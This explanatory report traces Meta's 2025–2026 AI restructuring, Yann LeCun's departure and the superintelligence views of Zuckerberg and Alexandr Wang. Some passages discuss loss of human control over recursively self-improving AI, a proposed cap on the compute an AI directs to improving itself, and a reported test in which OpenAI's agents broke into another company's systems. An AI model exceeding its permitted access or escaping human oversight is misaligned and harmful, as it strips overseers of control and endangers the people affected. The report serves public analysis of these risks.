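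In the memo, which Fortune published, Zuckerberg kept Llama in place. He wrote that he was excited about versions 4.1 and 4.2, and that the new laboratory would start "in parallel" on the models meant to reach the frontier. In practice, the existing teams would maintain the old models while the new laboratory built their successors. Zuckerberg described the new group as small and "talent-dense", and said he would ask several people from elsewhere in the AI organisation to join it.

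The eleven researchers Zuckerberg introduced show what he thought Meta lacked. Seven had come from OpenAI. Eight had worked on reasoning models, either OpenAI's o-series or Google's Gemini. The others specialised in image generation, voice and running models efficiently. Zuckerberg didn't credit any of them with work on world models, although one had built the perception software for Waymo's driverless cars.

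That was a change from April, when he had told Patel that reasoning models were good for mathematics and programming, but that a fast answer mattered more for most of Meta's uses because people did not want to wait half a minute. Two months later he was hiring mostly people who had built reasoning models. He may have come to think that reasoning was the way to superintelligence, or he may equally have noticed that Meta's competitors all had such models and Meta did not.

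Meta has published no figures on how MSL divided its chips, so outsiders don't know the split, but the reporting structure strongly suggests that FAIR was at a disadvantage. Wang ran TBD Lab himself and was also in charge of FAIR, so when FAIR wanted more computing power, it had to ask the manager of a team competing for the same chips. FAIR's position was already weak under Cox, who had also been responsible for both sides, but he had left building models to others.

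In *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, Goldman (2025) saw a risk in this arrangement because Wang is not a computer scientist and Meta's many researchers with doctorates might not take well to working for him. LeCun was the most prominent of them. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* confirms that he formally reported to Wang once MSL existed. He had not lost rank, because he still had one manager between himself and Zuckerberg. But Wang's main job was to build the best language model in the world, and LeCun was telling audiences that such models were a dead end.

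### Two chief scientists

In July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of MSL. Zhao had been one of the eleven people listed in the memo, with no special title. His entry listed ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o3 among the systems he had helped create at OpenAI. He had also led OpenAI's work on synthetic data, which is training examples written by models.

| | LeCun | Zhao |
|---|---|---|
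| Post | Chief scientist of FAIR, known publicly as Meta's chief AI scientist | Chief scientist of MSL |
| Covers | One laboratory | The whole division, which includes FAIR |
| Time frame | Long-term research on whatever follows language models | The next models, with a target of about a year |
| Known for | Image recognition, then world models | Language models, including ones that reason |

LeCun had never directed Llama, so Zhao's appointment took no work away from him, but it ended a confusion over his title that had benefited him. Until then, politicians, journalists and job candidates could assume that Meta's chief AI scientist spoke for the science behind its models, and this had apparently worried some of the researchers Zuckerberg was trying to hire. With Zhao in the post, a candidate from OpenAI could see that the division's senior scientist believed in language models and had made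 a career of building them.

### August and October

In August Wang split MSL into four groups. TBD Lab, under Wang, would build the large language models. Friedman's group would turn them into products, a third would run the data centres and software the others relied on, and FAIR was the fourth. Capital Brief reported that The Information counted this as Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months.

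Wang dissolved AGI Foundations, the unit Cox had created in May to run Llama. Its leaders, Al-Dahle and Frenkel, moved to "strategic" projects and reported to Wang. Connor Hayes, whom Cox had put in charge of AI products, had already left to run Threads, Meta's rival to X. So within three months, none of the three managers Cox had chosen still ran the team he had given them. FAIR, where LeCun, the company's best-known sceptic about language models, worked, kept its name and its own place on the organisation chart.

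On 22 October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in MSL, across FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure. TBD Lab lost nobody. It contained many of the highly paid recent recruits, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). MSL employed about 3,000 people that year, so the cuts removed about a fifth of the division if that figure includes the people who lost their jobs, or about a sixth if it doesn't. Meta gave no public breakdown by team. It encouraged those affected to apply for other jobs in the company, according to Virginia Business' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025).

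Wang told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Saving money was probably not the aim. Meta had promised to invest $72 billion in AI that year (Nusca, 2025, *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more*), and even if each of the 600 jobs had cost a million dollars a year, the total would have been under one per cent of that. A company short of money would also have stopped hiring for TBD Lab. The product side was getting new managers as it shrank. Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025) reported that five days after the cuts Meta moved Vishal Shah, who had led its virtual-reality "metaverse" project for four years, to run AI products under Friedman.

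FAIR's researchers had also lost some control over their work, because Meta now required extra review before they could publish. Such a rule makes more commercial sense for a paper that might help OpenAI or Google build a better language model than for research that is ten years from any product.

By the end of October Meta had put language models ahead of LeCun's research in allocating staff, managers and attention, but it had not established whether he was right. Nobody at Meta had directly compared language models with JEPA, and V-JEPA 2, his programme's best result, came out in June, the same month as the Scale deal. TBD Lab's models could not have settled the question either. If they had caught up with OpenAI's within a year, that would have shown that Wang's team was good at building language models, which LeCun had never said Meta couldn't do.

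### Did superintelligence have anything to do with it?

A simpler account explains the 2025 reorganisation without superintelligence. Llama 4 was poorly received, Behemoth stalled, and Zuckerberg replaced the people responsible. On this account, the talk of superintelligence gave recruits a more ambitious reason to join than fixing an existing chatbot.

Much of the evidence fits a commercial explanation. Executives were already considering changes of management in May, weeks before Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was coming into sight. He broke up the Llama managers' unit in August but left FAIR intact until October. If he had reorganised Meta to choose between two theories of intelligence, FAIR should have suffered first, and the Llama managers, who worked on the theory that won, should have kept their jobs. Analysts told Fortune (2025) in August that shareholders wanted what Meta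 had always promised them, better products that hold people's attention and so sell more advertising, and that superintelligent models would be a means to that.

But the October cuts are hard to reconcile with this account. FAIR had not built Llama 4, so that model's failure was no reason to cut FAIR. The cuts to the product teams fit the account even less well. If Meta had been worried mainly about its chatbot, it would have protected the teams that put it into WhatsApp and Instagram, yet it cut them and spared the laboratory working on unreleased models. Wang's wish for quicker decisions may explain why he wanted a smaller division, but not why he exempted the one team he ran himself.

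Zuckerberg's attempted acquisitions are harder to interpret. Before MSL existed, he tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It had no product and did not intend to sell one until it had built superintelligence, so improving Meta's apps is an unlikely reason for the bid. But the company's main asset was Sutskever, whom any developer of language models would have wanted, and Zuckerberg also approached Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine that people already use.

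The failure of Llama 4 explains the timing of the reorganisation and the choice of whom to replace, but not why Zuckerberg preferred stronger general models to better features. To prefer stronger models, he had to believe that language models could still improve a great deal, and his disagreement with LeCun was about this question of method. Outsiders can infer little from that belief about when he expected superintelligence. A chief executive who expected only a very profitable market for AI assistants would also have wanted the best model and might have paid heavily for the people to build it. The deadline in Zuckerberg's memo was for catching up with OpenAI and Google, and it would have made sense whether he thought superintelligence was three years away or fifteen.

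## Did LeCun leave because of the disagreement?

The disagreement was part of the reason. LeCun began calling language models a dead end soon after ChatGPT appeared, and he kept saying so for about three years while working at Meta. But by the autumn of 2025, his laboratory was part of a division whose leaders were building language models and wanted results within about a year.

### The announcement and the new company

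On 11 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that LeCun planned to leave and start his own company. He confirmed it on 19 November in public posts and in a memo to colleagues, which Bloomberg obtained and reported in *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). He would stay until the end of the year.

LeCun said his new company would continue the research on world models he had been doing at FAIR and New York University. He wrote that Meta would be a partner and "will have access to its innovations", according to Bloomberg's full report, carried by NDTV. He said some uses of the technology overlapped with Meta's business but many did not, so an independent company could spread it more widely. He also thanked Zuckerberg, Bosworth, Cox and Mike Schroepfer, a former chief technology officer, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*.

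Business Insider's *Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, is walking away after 12 years* reported that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the departure and the partnership but gave no terms. A month later, Smith (2025) reported in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* that Meta would not invest.

LeCun founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris in December. He became executive chairman and chose Alexandre LeBrun, the founder of the French health-software company Nabla, as chief executive. The company was then seeking €500 million (about $586 million) at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. In March 2026 it announced that it had raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. At the time, this was the largest seed round (the earliest stage of outside funding) that any European start-up had raised.

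### Four accounts from LeCun

| Date | Occasion | Reason LeCun gave |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Memo and public posts | An independent company could have a broader impact |
| December 2025 | AI-Pulse conference | New kinds of research have to happen outside Silicon Valley, which is "completely hypnotized" by generative AI |
| January 2026 | Financial Times interview | Staying had become "politically difficult"; the new hires believed only in language models |
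| June 2026 | VivaTech conference | FAIR had to serve short-term goals, and there was talk of restricting publications |

These accounts are compatible, but LeCun became more critical of Meta after he left. He said the most in the January interview, although Storyboard18 noted that even there he did not say explicitly why he had gone. "Politically difficult" probably refers to office politics. The Decoder reported that he and Zuckerberg had also grown apart over the Trump administration, which LeCun criticised while Zuckerberg supported parts of its economic policy. LeCun isn't known to have given that as a reason for leaving.

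The interview gives only LeCun's side, and he gave it while AMI Labs was raising money. As a founder seeking investment in world models, he had an interest in describing his old employer as captivated by the wrong technology. Meta did not immediately respond to Benzinga's request for comment. However, LeCun's account is more believable because some of his remarks did not help his case. He said that Zuckerberg liked his world-model research, and that Wang learned fast and knew what he didn't know.

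### The dispute over language models

LeCun told the Financial Times that Meta's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled", meaning convinced that language models would lead to superintelligence. The Decoder reported that he was sure many people at Meta, "including perhaps Alex", would have liked him to stop telling the world otherwise. He was guessing at what his colleagues wanted and did not claim that anyone had asked him to keep quiet.

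Bloomberg's reporters had heard something similar from people familiar with the company six weeks earlier. According to the version NDTV published, several employees tried to keep LeCun away from public speaking events after Llama 4 and the turn towards superintelligence. They no longer saw him as representing Meta's AI strategy and did not trust him to stay on message. He was also a leading supporter of releasing models openly as Meta moved away from it, so he was likely to contradict the company on that subject too.

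Both accounts describe a disagreement about method. LeCun's colleagues objected to his saying that language models would never lead to superintelligence, and nobody is reported to have complained about his timeline. They would probably have accepted his telling audiences that language models would get there by 2040.

On 15 December, the podcast The Information Bottleneck released *Yann LeCun* (2025), an interview in which LeCun called the industry's path to superintelligence "complete bullshit". He described that path as feeding language models more synthetic data and hiring thousands of people to train them. Zhao had specialised in synthetic data and Wang in hiring such people, though LeCun may not have had either man in mind. LeCun was still on Meta's staff, but he had already announced his departure, so he had little to lose by speaking openly.

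Some commentators thought LeCun left mainly because of the scientific dispute. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, argued that a scientist who thinks the industry is chasing the wrong breakthrough won't last long at a company desperate to catch up. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) attributed LeCun's criticism of Wang to a disagreement about the future of AI.

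The dispute alone doesn't explain why LeCun left when he did, because he had held the same view throughout 2023 and 2024. Olson's account explains the timing better, since Meta was much more desperate to catch up after Llama 4 than before.

### Wang and Llama 4

Landymore attributes most of the departure to LeCun's relationship with Zuckerberg and Wang. LeCun called Wang "young" and "inexperienced", and said Wang had no experience of research or of what would attract or repel a researcher. He also said, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," but added that Wang wasn't telling him what to do.

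LeCun was used to having a boss, but Wang was not a researcher and also ran a team that competed with FAIR for chips. The Decoder reported that, according to insiders, LeCun had considered leaving in mid-2025, when Wang arrived, after structural changes reduced his team's influence. That account is better evidence of why he left than the criticism he made afterwards.

A columnist at The Information wrote around the same time that LeCun and Wang "might get on famously", because Wang had no obvious ties to the established thinking in AI. The columnist also wondered how long LeCun would stay, and could imagine him raising billions for his own venture, as Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati had done after leaving OpenAI. LeCun did later leave to start his own company.

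Wang responded to LeCun's criticism in May 2026 on the Core Memory podcast, in *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026). He called the hostility between people in AI "unfortunate". He said he had met LeCun in India a few weeks after the criticism, and that LeCun had congratulated the division on Muse Spark, its first model. In Business Insider's *Alexandr Wang wants AI's feuding leaders to take a chill pill* (2026), Wang calls LeCun "very outspoken" and says everyone always knows what he is thinking. In the remarks quoted there, Wang doesn't dispute that he lacked research experience or say whether he had wanted LeCun to keep quiet.

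The failure of Llama 4 affected LeCun only indirectly. He told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved, and so sidelined the whole GenAI organisation. Landymore writes that LeCun blamed the failure on Zuckerberg's pressure on LeCun's own unit, which doesn't fit, because LeCun had no part in the model. But if Llama 4 had done well, Zuckerberg would have had much less reason to bring in Wang and the researchers from OpenAI, and LeCun might have kept his old arrangement for longer.

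### Resources and publishing

LeCun gave his most concrete reasons at VivaTech in June 2026. He said Zuckerberg created TBD Lab to connect FAIR with the Llama group, and that FAIR then had to work towards the new lab's short-term goals. There was also talk of restricting what researchers could publish, and by then, French Tech Journal reported, LeCun "was done". He insisted he wasn't bitter and still had good relations with Zuckerberg and Bosworth.

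The best-supported explanation is that LeCun left because FAIR was losing resources and freedom. Bloomberg's sources said that he had trouble getting resources as Meta concentrated on competing with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Information had reported before he left that the new review of publications bothered him, so he did not invent the complaint afterwards. Meta's own actions, including the October job cuts at FAIR, also support this explanation. The timing fits too, since FAIR lost much of its freedom during 2025.

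LeCun could ignore Llama as long as he kept the freedom Facebook had promised him in 2013. Once Meta reduced that freedom, he had less reason to stay at a company whose main project he thought would never reach human-level intelligence.

### The chance to raise money

Investors gave LeCun a way to leave Meta, and he raised more from them than he had asked for. But Meta had promised to invest $72 billion in AI in 2025, and at that rate it spent the equivalent of AMI Labs' entire funding round about every five days. Meta could easily have afforded his programme. If he was short of resources there, it was because Zuckerberg and Wang gave other work priority.

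The availability of money doesn't explain why he left when he did, either. Investors had been backing start-ups by well-known AI researchers for years, including Mistral in 2023. LeCun could probably have raised a large sum then too, but he stayed at Meta.

Leaving Meta did let LeCun pursue applications that the company couldn't offer him. Nabla will get first access to AMI Labs' world models and hopes to use them in medical systems that American regulators can certify. Medical software is far from Meta's advertising business, so his original explanation, that many uses of the technology lay outside Meta's interests, was not merely polite.

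Running a company has also given LeCun a reason to promise quick results. In January 2025 he predicted that the current approach would last another three to five years. In a May 2026 interview, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he predicted that the industry would recognise the change of approach by early 2027. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta’s ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on...*, presented the funding round as LeCun's attempt to prove Meta wrong.

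### Did Meta remove a dissenter?

Nobody has reported that Meta dismissed LeCun or asked him to go. He announced his own departure, stayed for another six weeks, and left with a promise of partnership. The terms haven't been published, so outsiders can't tell whether the partnership is substantial or was mainly a friendly way to part.

The change of management would probably have pushed out a long-term researcher of LeCun's rank whatever he thought of language models. The job cuts and publication rules applied to all of FAIR, including people who did not object to Meta's strategy. But LeCun's views left him with fewer options. A FAIR researcher who believed in language models could have moved closer to TBD Lab's work and benefited from the reorganisation. LeCun, at 65, would have had to help with a project he considered a dead end or see his own work scaled back.

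LeCun's departure was mostly an ordinary result of a change in strategy and management, though some employees also tried to keep a critic out of view. It is weak evidence that Meta removed someone for having a dissenting timeline. LeCun's research might not have reached Meta's customers for years or even decades, while Zuckerberg wanted competitive models in about one year. Zuckerberg could have chosen the same strategy whether he expected superintelligence in 2028 or 2045.

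## Do Meta's present leaders agree with one another?

Since LeCun left, the two people with the most say over Meta's AI work, Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, have both said publicly that superintelligence is near. Both have also staked the company on language models. They talk about the danger differently. In August 2026 Zuckerberg complained that AI developers dwelt too much on doom, while in November Wang warned that people could lose control of the technology.

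### Zuckerberg's essay

Zuckerberg wrote in a long essay on 10 August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". This is the clearest timeline he has given the general public, though he had told investors much the same a year earlier. He had already made the argument in the Wall Street Journal in late July, writing that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*.

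In the essay he said he was surprised that so much of what AI developers say is "filled with doom". He did not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He worried most that superintelligence would be concentrated in a few hands. He thought that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. Similarly, he argued that a single owner of superintelligence could break into almost any computer system, while billions of owners would use it to repair their own.

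He concluded that no company or government should try to build one well-behaved superintelligence for everybody, because people want different things and no system can serve all of them at once. Meta would instead give each person an agent that pursues that person's goals. As an example of what he disliked, he cited a leading model that had refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school because it objected to standardised testing.

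The newsletter Platformer objected that the essay turned AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the more pressing question is whether anyone can control the systems. OpenAI's agents had recently made this more than a theoretical worry. The criticism is fair about the essay's emphasis, but Zuckerberg did discuss loss of control. He described "the singular superintelligence we fear" as a self-improving AI that becomes so efficient that it outweighs everyone else combined. Unlike the people he was criticising, he proposed having many competing AIs that keep one another in check.

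Lawyers and hackers suit Zuckerberg's argument because they work against other lawyers and hackers. The argument is weaker where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be with biological weapons. He conceded that there were few precedents for judging that risk and proposed to adjust if harmful cases began to appear. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, rejected the whole approach. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to pause advanced AI development.

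### No industry-wide slowdown

Five weeks later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted laboratories to pace their development, and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Zuckerberg answered on 15 September in a post on X. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, placed the post closer to the view of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that companies should "run as fast as they can".

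Zuckerberg wrote that laboratories already have a strong incentive to make their models behave, because people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask. CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) reports that he also counted legal liability as an incentive. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports his position that each company is responsible for the safety of its own technology.

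That incentive works best on faults that customers can see. Someone whose agent books the wrong flight will notice and complain. But the users of an AI that does research inside a laboratory are the company's own engineers, not customers, and they are under pressure to move fast. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, before any customer could have refused to use them.

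Zuckerberg offered Meta's delay of Muse as evidence. The company had put off releasing the personal agent, which it launched in early September, because of safety and security concerns. He said it had not waited for competitors to promise the same, because "it was clearly the right thing for people and for us".

Wang also discussed those months on a podcast in October. According to 龙's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Alexandr Wang谈打造Muse*, Meta had a prototype within a week or two of February's board memos on the idea, and fewer than 200 people then spent seven months turning it into a product. The prototype was sometimes magical but mostly crashed. The team listed more than a hundred behaviours in a spreadsheet and set a minimum standard for each, and failing one could block the release. At some checkpoints 80 were green and 20 still red, and Wang said they knew that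 was not good enough. The first version to pass everything ran on a specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3.

This supports Zuckerberg's claim that Meta held Muse back until it met a standard. But much of the work Wang described was ordinary engineering to make the program reliable, which Meta would have had to do anyway. Neither man is reported to have said when Muse was originally due, or how many of the red items concerned safety, so outsiders can't tell how long Meta delayed Muse for safety alone.

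The delay also fits awkwardly with the August essay, in which Zuckerberg wrote that even a two-month lead in AI is "incredibly valuable" and that a policy delaying American models by a month could endanger the country's leadership. He could consistently argue that a company should decide for itself when to wait, although that leaves the decision with the people who lose most by waiting.

His refusal also matters to other companies. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued in October that a coordinated slowdown fails if one participant won't comply, and that Meta's newest models had made it important enough to cause such a failure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still had stronger public models in December, but Meta can discourage an agreement if it is close enough behind that they fear it would overtake them while they waited.

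### Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026 Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". He was reacting to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Anthropic's Claude. Wang described the work as done "with the help of an alien mind that we don't understand", and said that building an atomic bomb was a homework problem by comparison. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies each step, although some news stories treated it as an unchecked claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

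Wang drew a larger conclusion from it, that models "are clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research" (Lichtenberg, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, 2026). He thought the remaining obstacles were know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation. He also pointed to two years of progress in programming, hacking and AI agents, according to *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

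In 2025, Zuckerberg had made the same point about experiments as a reason to doubt that recursive self-improvement would be very fast, but Wang did not find it very reassuring.

He said it was hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Giella reported that he found it "equally hard" to imagine them keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than humans in every field. Research could move faster than people can understand or monitor, according to *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Wang wrote that what humanity did "over the next year" would greatly affect the future.

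He also criticised his own industry, writing that it was lazy to think that superintelligence was inevitable and that the only problem left was to build it safely. He said society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and that companies had to depart from the "default path". The New Indian Express calls this a fundamental rethink of how the industry builds AI, but the press quoted no specific rule or limit he proposed.

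### The reaction

The post drew more than 8 million views in its first half day, according to The Next Web, and alarmed people on both the left and the right. Jon Favreau, once Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, called it madness, using an expletive, and wanted elected officials to do everything possible to stop the labs. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings the country needed. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The journalist Jemele Hill compared Wang to the scientist in a disaster film who warns about a meteor while everyone keeps writing grocery lists.

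The meteor comparison leaves out that Wang's own division is building one of the AI systems being compared to meteors. His critics asked why someone who believed this was still doing the work. Zuckerberg had asked nearly the same question about other laboratories in August.

Wang replied to Favreau that he was saying "this path is not inevitable" and that leaders mattered more than ever. He said he was proud of the safety work he and Zuckerberg had done, and that Meta was investing more in it every day. He cited the Muse delay and said Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, "including our own", to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve people and customers. So when people asked Wang what should be done, his answer was largely Zuckerberg's policy.

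### Date, danger and remedy

| | Zuckerberg, July to September 2026 | Wang, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | People will use superintelligence "in the next few years" | "Arriving", with no year |
| Is it inevitable? | Treats its existence as settled | Calls that assumption lazy |
| Main danger | One owner, or one AI, holding it alone | People losing control of systems far smarter than they are |
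| Remedy | Spread it widely; spend most computing power on people; no industry-wide slowdown | Leave the "default path"; refuse a "handover"; build technology that gives people more agency |

Wang and Zuckerberg are close on dates, as far as their words show. Wang's "arriving" sounds more immediate, but he was describing a direction. His remark about the next year concerned what people should do during it, and he did not say that superintelligence would exist by November 2027. Zuckerberg's few years, counted from August 2026, would end around 2029 or 2030. Both positions are far from that of LeCun, who mocked the talk of superintelligence that followed the proof.

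Zuckerberg may also be forecasting something less powerful than Wang was describing. In Zuckerberg's essay, the superintelligence that people will soon use plans recipes, tutors adults and designs drugs under their direction. Wang was writing about systems a thousand times more capable than any person. A superhuman tutor could arrive years before such systems, so both men could be right. But Zuckerberg also discusses self-improving AI as a real prospect in the essay, so he isn't using "superintelligence" only to mean a good assistant, as he sometimes seemed to in 2025.

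The clearest disagreement is over control. Zuckerberg wants billions of people to direct superintelligent agents that hold one another in check. That might stop any single agent from dominating, but it doesn't explain how a person could direct something a thousand times smarter, the situation in which Wang found human control hard to imagine. Zuckerberg answers that billions of people will adopt agents only if they can trust them, so wide adoption would show that the problem had been solved. But people also adopt things that turn out to work against them, and a very capable agent could earn trust for years before it had any reason to betray it.

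### Does Meta want a ban on recursive self-improvement?

Meta's own statements contradict accounts that it supports a ban on recursive self-improvement. In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that any laboratory that does not let its AI direct a substantial amount of computing power towards improving itself "will inherently fall behind". He wanted Meta and others to build enough capacity to put some of it into self-improvement "to remain competitive", while the "significant majority" went to people's own goals. This limits the share of computing power used for self-improvement, but the amount can keep growing as Meta builds data centres.

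Neither man has said how large the majority is. Zuckerberg called it a "significant majority", and Wang called it "the vast majority" in his reply to Favreau. Sixty per cent might satisfy the first phrase, but most readers would expect at least eighty or ninety from the second. Meta's capacity had passed five gigawatts by October, according to *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interview with both men. A tenth of that would be half a gigawatt, enough for a very large research programme. Meta would need much of the rest to serve its billions of users even without the commitment, so the commitment may constrain it little.

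A harder problem is that, on the numbers in the essay's own example, giving most computing power to people does not keep the balance in their favour. Zuckerberg supposes that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. With 5 per cent of the world's computing power, such a system would have the equivalent of 500 units against 95 for everyone else. Even with 1 per cent, it would have 100 against 99.

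The limit could still work if the improvements spread. If the laboratory used the new methods in the agents it offers the public, or competitors copied them, the other 95 per cent would become more productive too. Zuckerberg says elsewhere in the essay that AI companies copy innovations within months. Whether that is soon enough depends on how fast the system improves, which he does not estimate. His 100-fold gain is hypothetical, and a gain of three or four times would be much less dangerous.

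He also wrote that letting an AI pursue goals of its own "is not inherently harmful by itself", provided that people keep the greater power, and that the laboratories should "coordinate and adjust" if the AI behaved harmfully. Wang used the limit to reassure Favreau, but he had also written that fully unconstrained self-improvement would escape human control. The two statements are compatible because Meta proposes a constraint, but they differ on how much that constraint would accomplish.

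Zuckerberg's other safeguards mostly apply to products. Meta's independent directors can now approve the safety criteria for releasing a model and review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg does not say in the essay that they can stop Meta from training a model or using it internally. He said he should not be the sole decision-maker, but he controls a majority of the shareholder votes, and shareholders elect the directors. He also proposed that laboratories give the government copies of unfinished models, so that its engineers could repair critical systems early without delaying the public release.

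### Two opinions or two audiences?

Wang and Zuckerberg had been working closely together before Wang's post, so it was probably not a revolt against Zuckerberg. In the podcast interview that 龙 reported, Wang said he and Nat Friedman had helped draft Zuckerberg's 2025 text on personal superintelligence. He had told Zuckerberg early on that Meta's strength lay in people's personal lives, not in coding for companies. In February 2026 he and Friedman each wrote to Meta's board to argue for personal agents. The strategy in the August essay is therefore partly Wang's.

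Six weeks before his warning, Wang joined Zuckerberg and John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, for the Cheeky Pint interview. Wang described an agent that buys him obscure teas, and Zuckerberg described one that watches him through cameras in his gym and coaches him between rounds of martial arts. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports from the same conversation that Meta's finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". The worry was that the models might not be good enough.

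The two men may divide the work, with Zuckerberg addressing customers and politicians while Wang addresses researchers. The essay reads like a policy document, since it asks the government to ease construction, leave open models alone and avoid delaying releases. Talk of losing control would weaken that case. Wang addressed his complaint about lazy thinking to the AI industry, where many researchers share his fears and might prefer a boss who admits to them. That could help Meta, whose recruiting has suffered from doubts about its seriousness. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*, written during the 2025 hiring campaign, suggested researchers could sense a lack of vision at the company.

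However, nobody has reported that Meta planned the post for that purpose. If it did, the post was poor public relations, because it prompted calls for the kind of regulation Zuckerberg opposes and Wang spent the following hours explaining himself. The simplest explanation is that the proof shook Wang and he said what he thought. Zuckerberg wrote three months earlier, before the proof existed, so timing may explain part of the gap between them.

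Their disagreement has had no visible effect on Meta's plans. Wang has not asked the company to slow down, and he could not impose a slowdown even if he asked for one. LeCun's disagreement mattered more because it was about what Meta should build, and choosing language models meant fewer chips for his research. Wang's concerns would matter in the same way if he wanted Meta to keep some of its chips off AI self-improvement while competitors used theirs for it.

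### Zhao, Friedman and the staff

Shengjia Zhao, the division's chief scientist, appears to have said nothing in public about when superintelligence will come or how dangerous it will be. His career in language models and reasoning shows what he thinks of the method, but is compatible with almost any timeline. Transformer read his promotion as a sign that Zuckerberg had struggled to hire a chief scientist from outside, which bears on Meta's standing with researchers but not on Zhao's own views.

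Friedman's best-known reaction to AI was to a personal agent. Wang said that Friedman's first weeks with it had left him somewhere between fear and elation. Friedman had told it that he wanted to drink more water, and it watched him through a security camera and congratulated him when he did. His memo to the board included the principle "trust is a must". His worry is about privacy and how much of their lives people will hand over to a machine, and Zuckerberg's promise of a private mode that even Meta can't read addresses it. This worry differs considerably from Wang's fear of losing control of the technology altogether.

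Some of Meta's senior staff have gone further than Zuckerberg or Wang. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including senior people from Meta, had signed a statement asking the American government to help them pace AI progress. Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown, so they openly disagree with him about it. Clark's total covers all the companies, and a few signatures from Meta would be weak evidence of what most of its researchers think.

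## What can outsiders infer from Meta's spending, contracts and filings?

Zuckerberg risked very little when he wrote in Meta's August 2026 essay that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years", because he gave no firm deadline or testable definition. The claim could also help him recruit ambitious researchers, who want to work where they expect the breakthrough, and give shareholders a reason to accept enormous spending. He might therefore have written it whether he firmly believed it or only half believed it and needed staff. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) had already found his pitch too modest for Meta's spending, which suggested an ambition to change the world rather than to offer personal AI in smart glasses.

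LeCun's remarks while he worked at Meta are stronger evidence of what he believed, because they undercut his employer's main AI project and lost him the trust of some colleagues. People rarely accept those consequences for an opinion they don't hold. He could still have been sincere and wrong, and he had his own research programme to promote. His incentives changed once he was raising money for it.

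A few of Zuckerberg's remarks also went against his interests, so he had little reason to make them insincerely. In September 2025, while asking investors to accept a huge building programme, he said on the podcast Access that a collapse like those that followed the railway and dot-com booms was "definitely a possibility" (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*).

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg came close to giving a date. He told The Information's founder, Jessica Lessin, that Meta should "bet and act as if" superintelligence would be ready in two to three years, according to Shein (2025), in *Meta’s Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*. He added, "I believe there's a shot at that" (quoted by Siegler in the newsletter Spyglass). This was a rule for how Meta should behave, and he could hold to it even if he thought superintelligence would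 probably take longer.

### What Meta has spent

Spending is harder to fake than public statements. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's capital expenditure, mostly on data centres and chips, came to $72 billion in 2025. That was the top of the range Meta had given that October. Its first forecast for 2026 was $115 billion to $135 billion. Meta (2026) attributed the growth to Meta Superintelligence Labs and the core business, meaning the apps and their advertising. It then raised the bottom of the 2026 range three times.

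| Forecast given in | Capital expenditure for 2026 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
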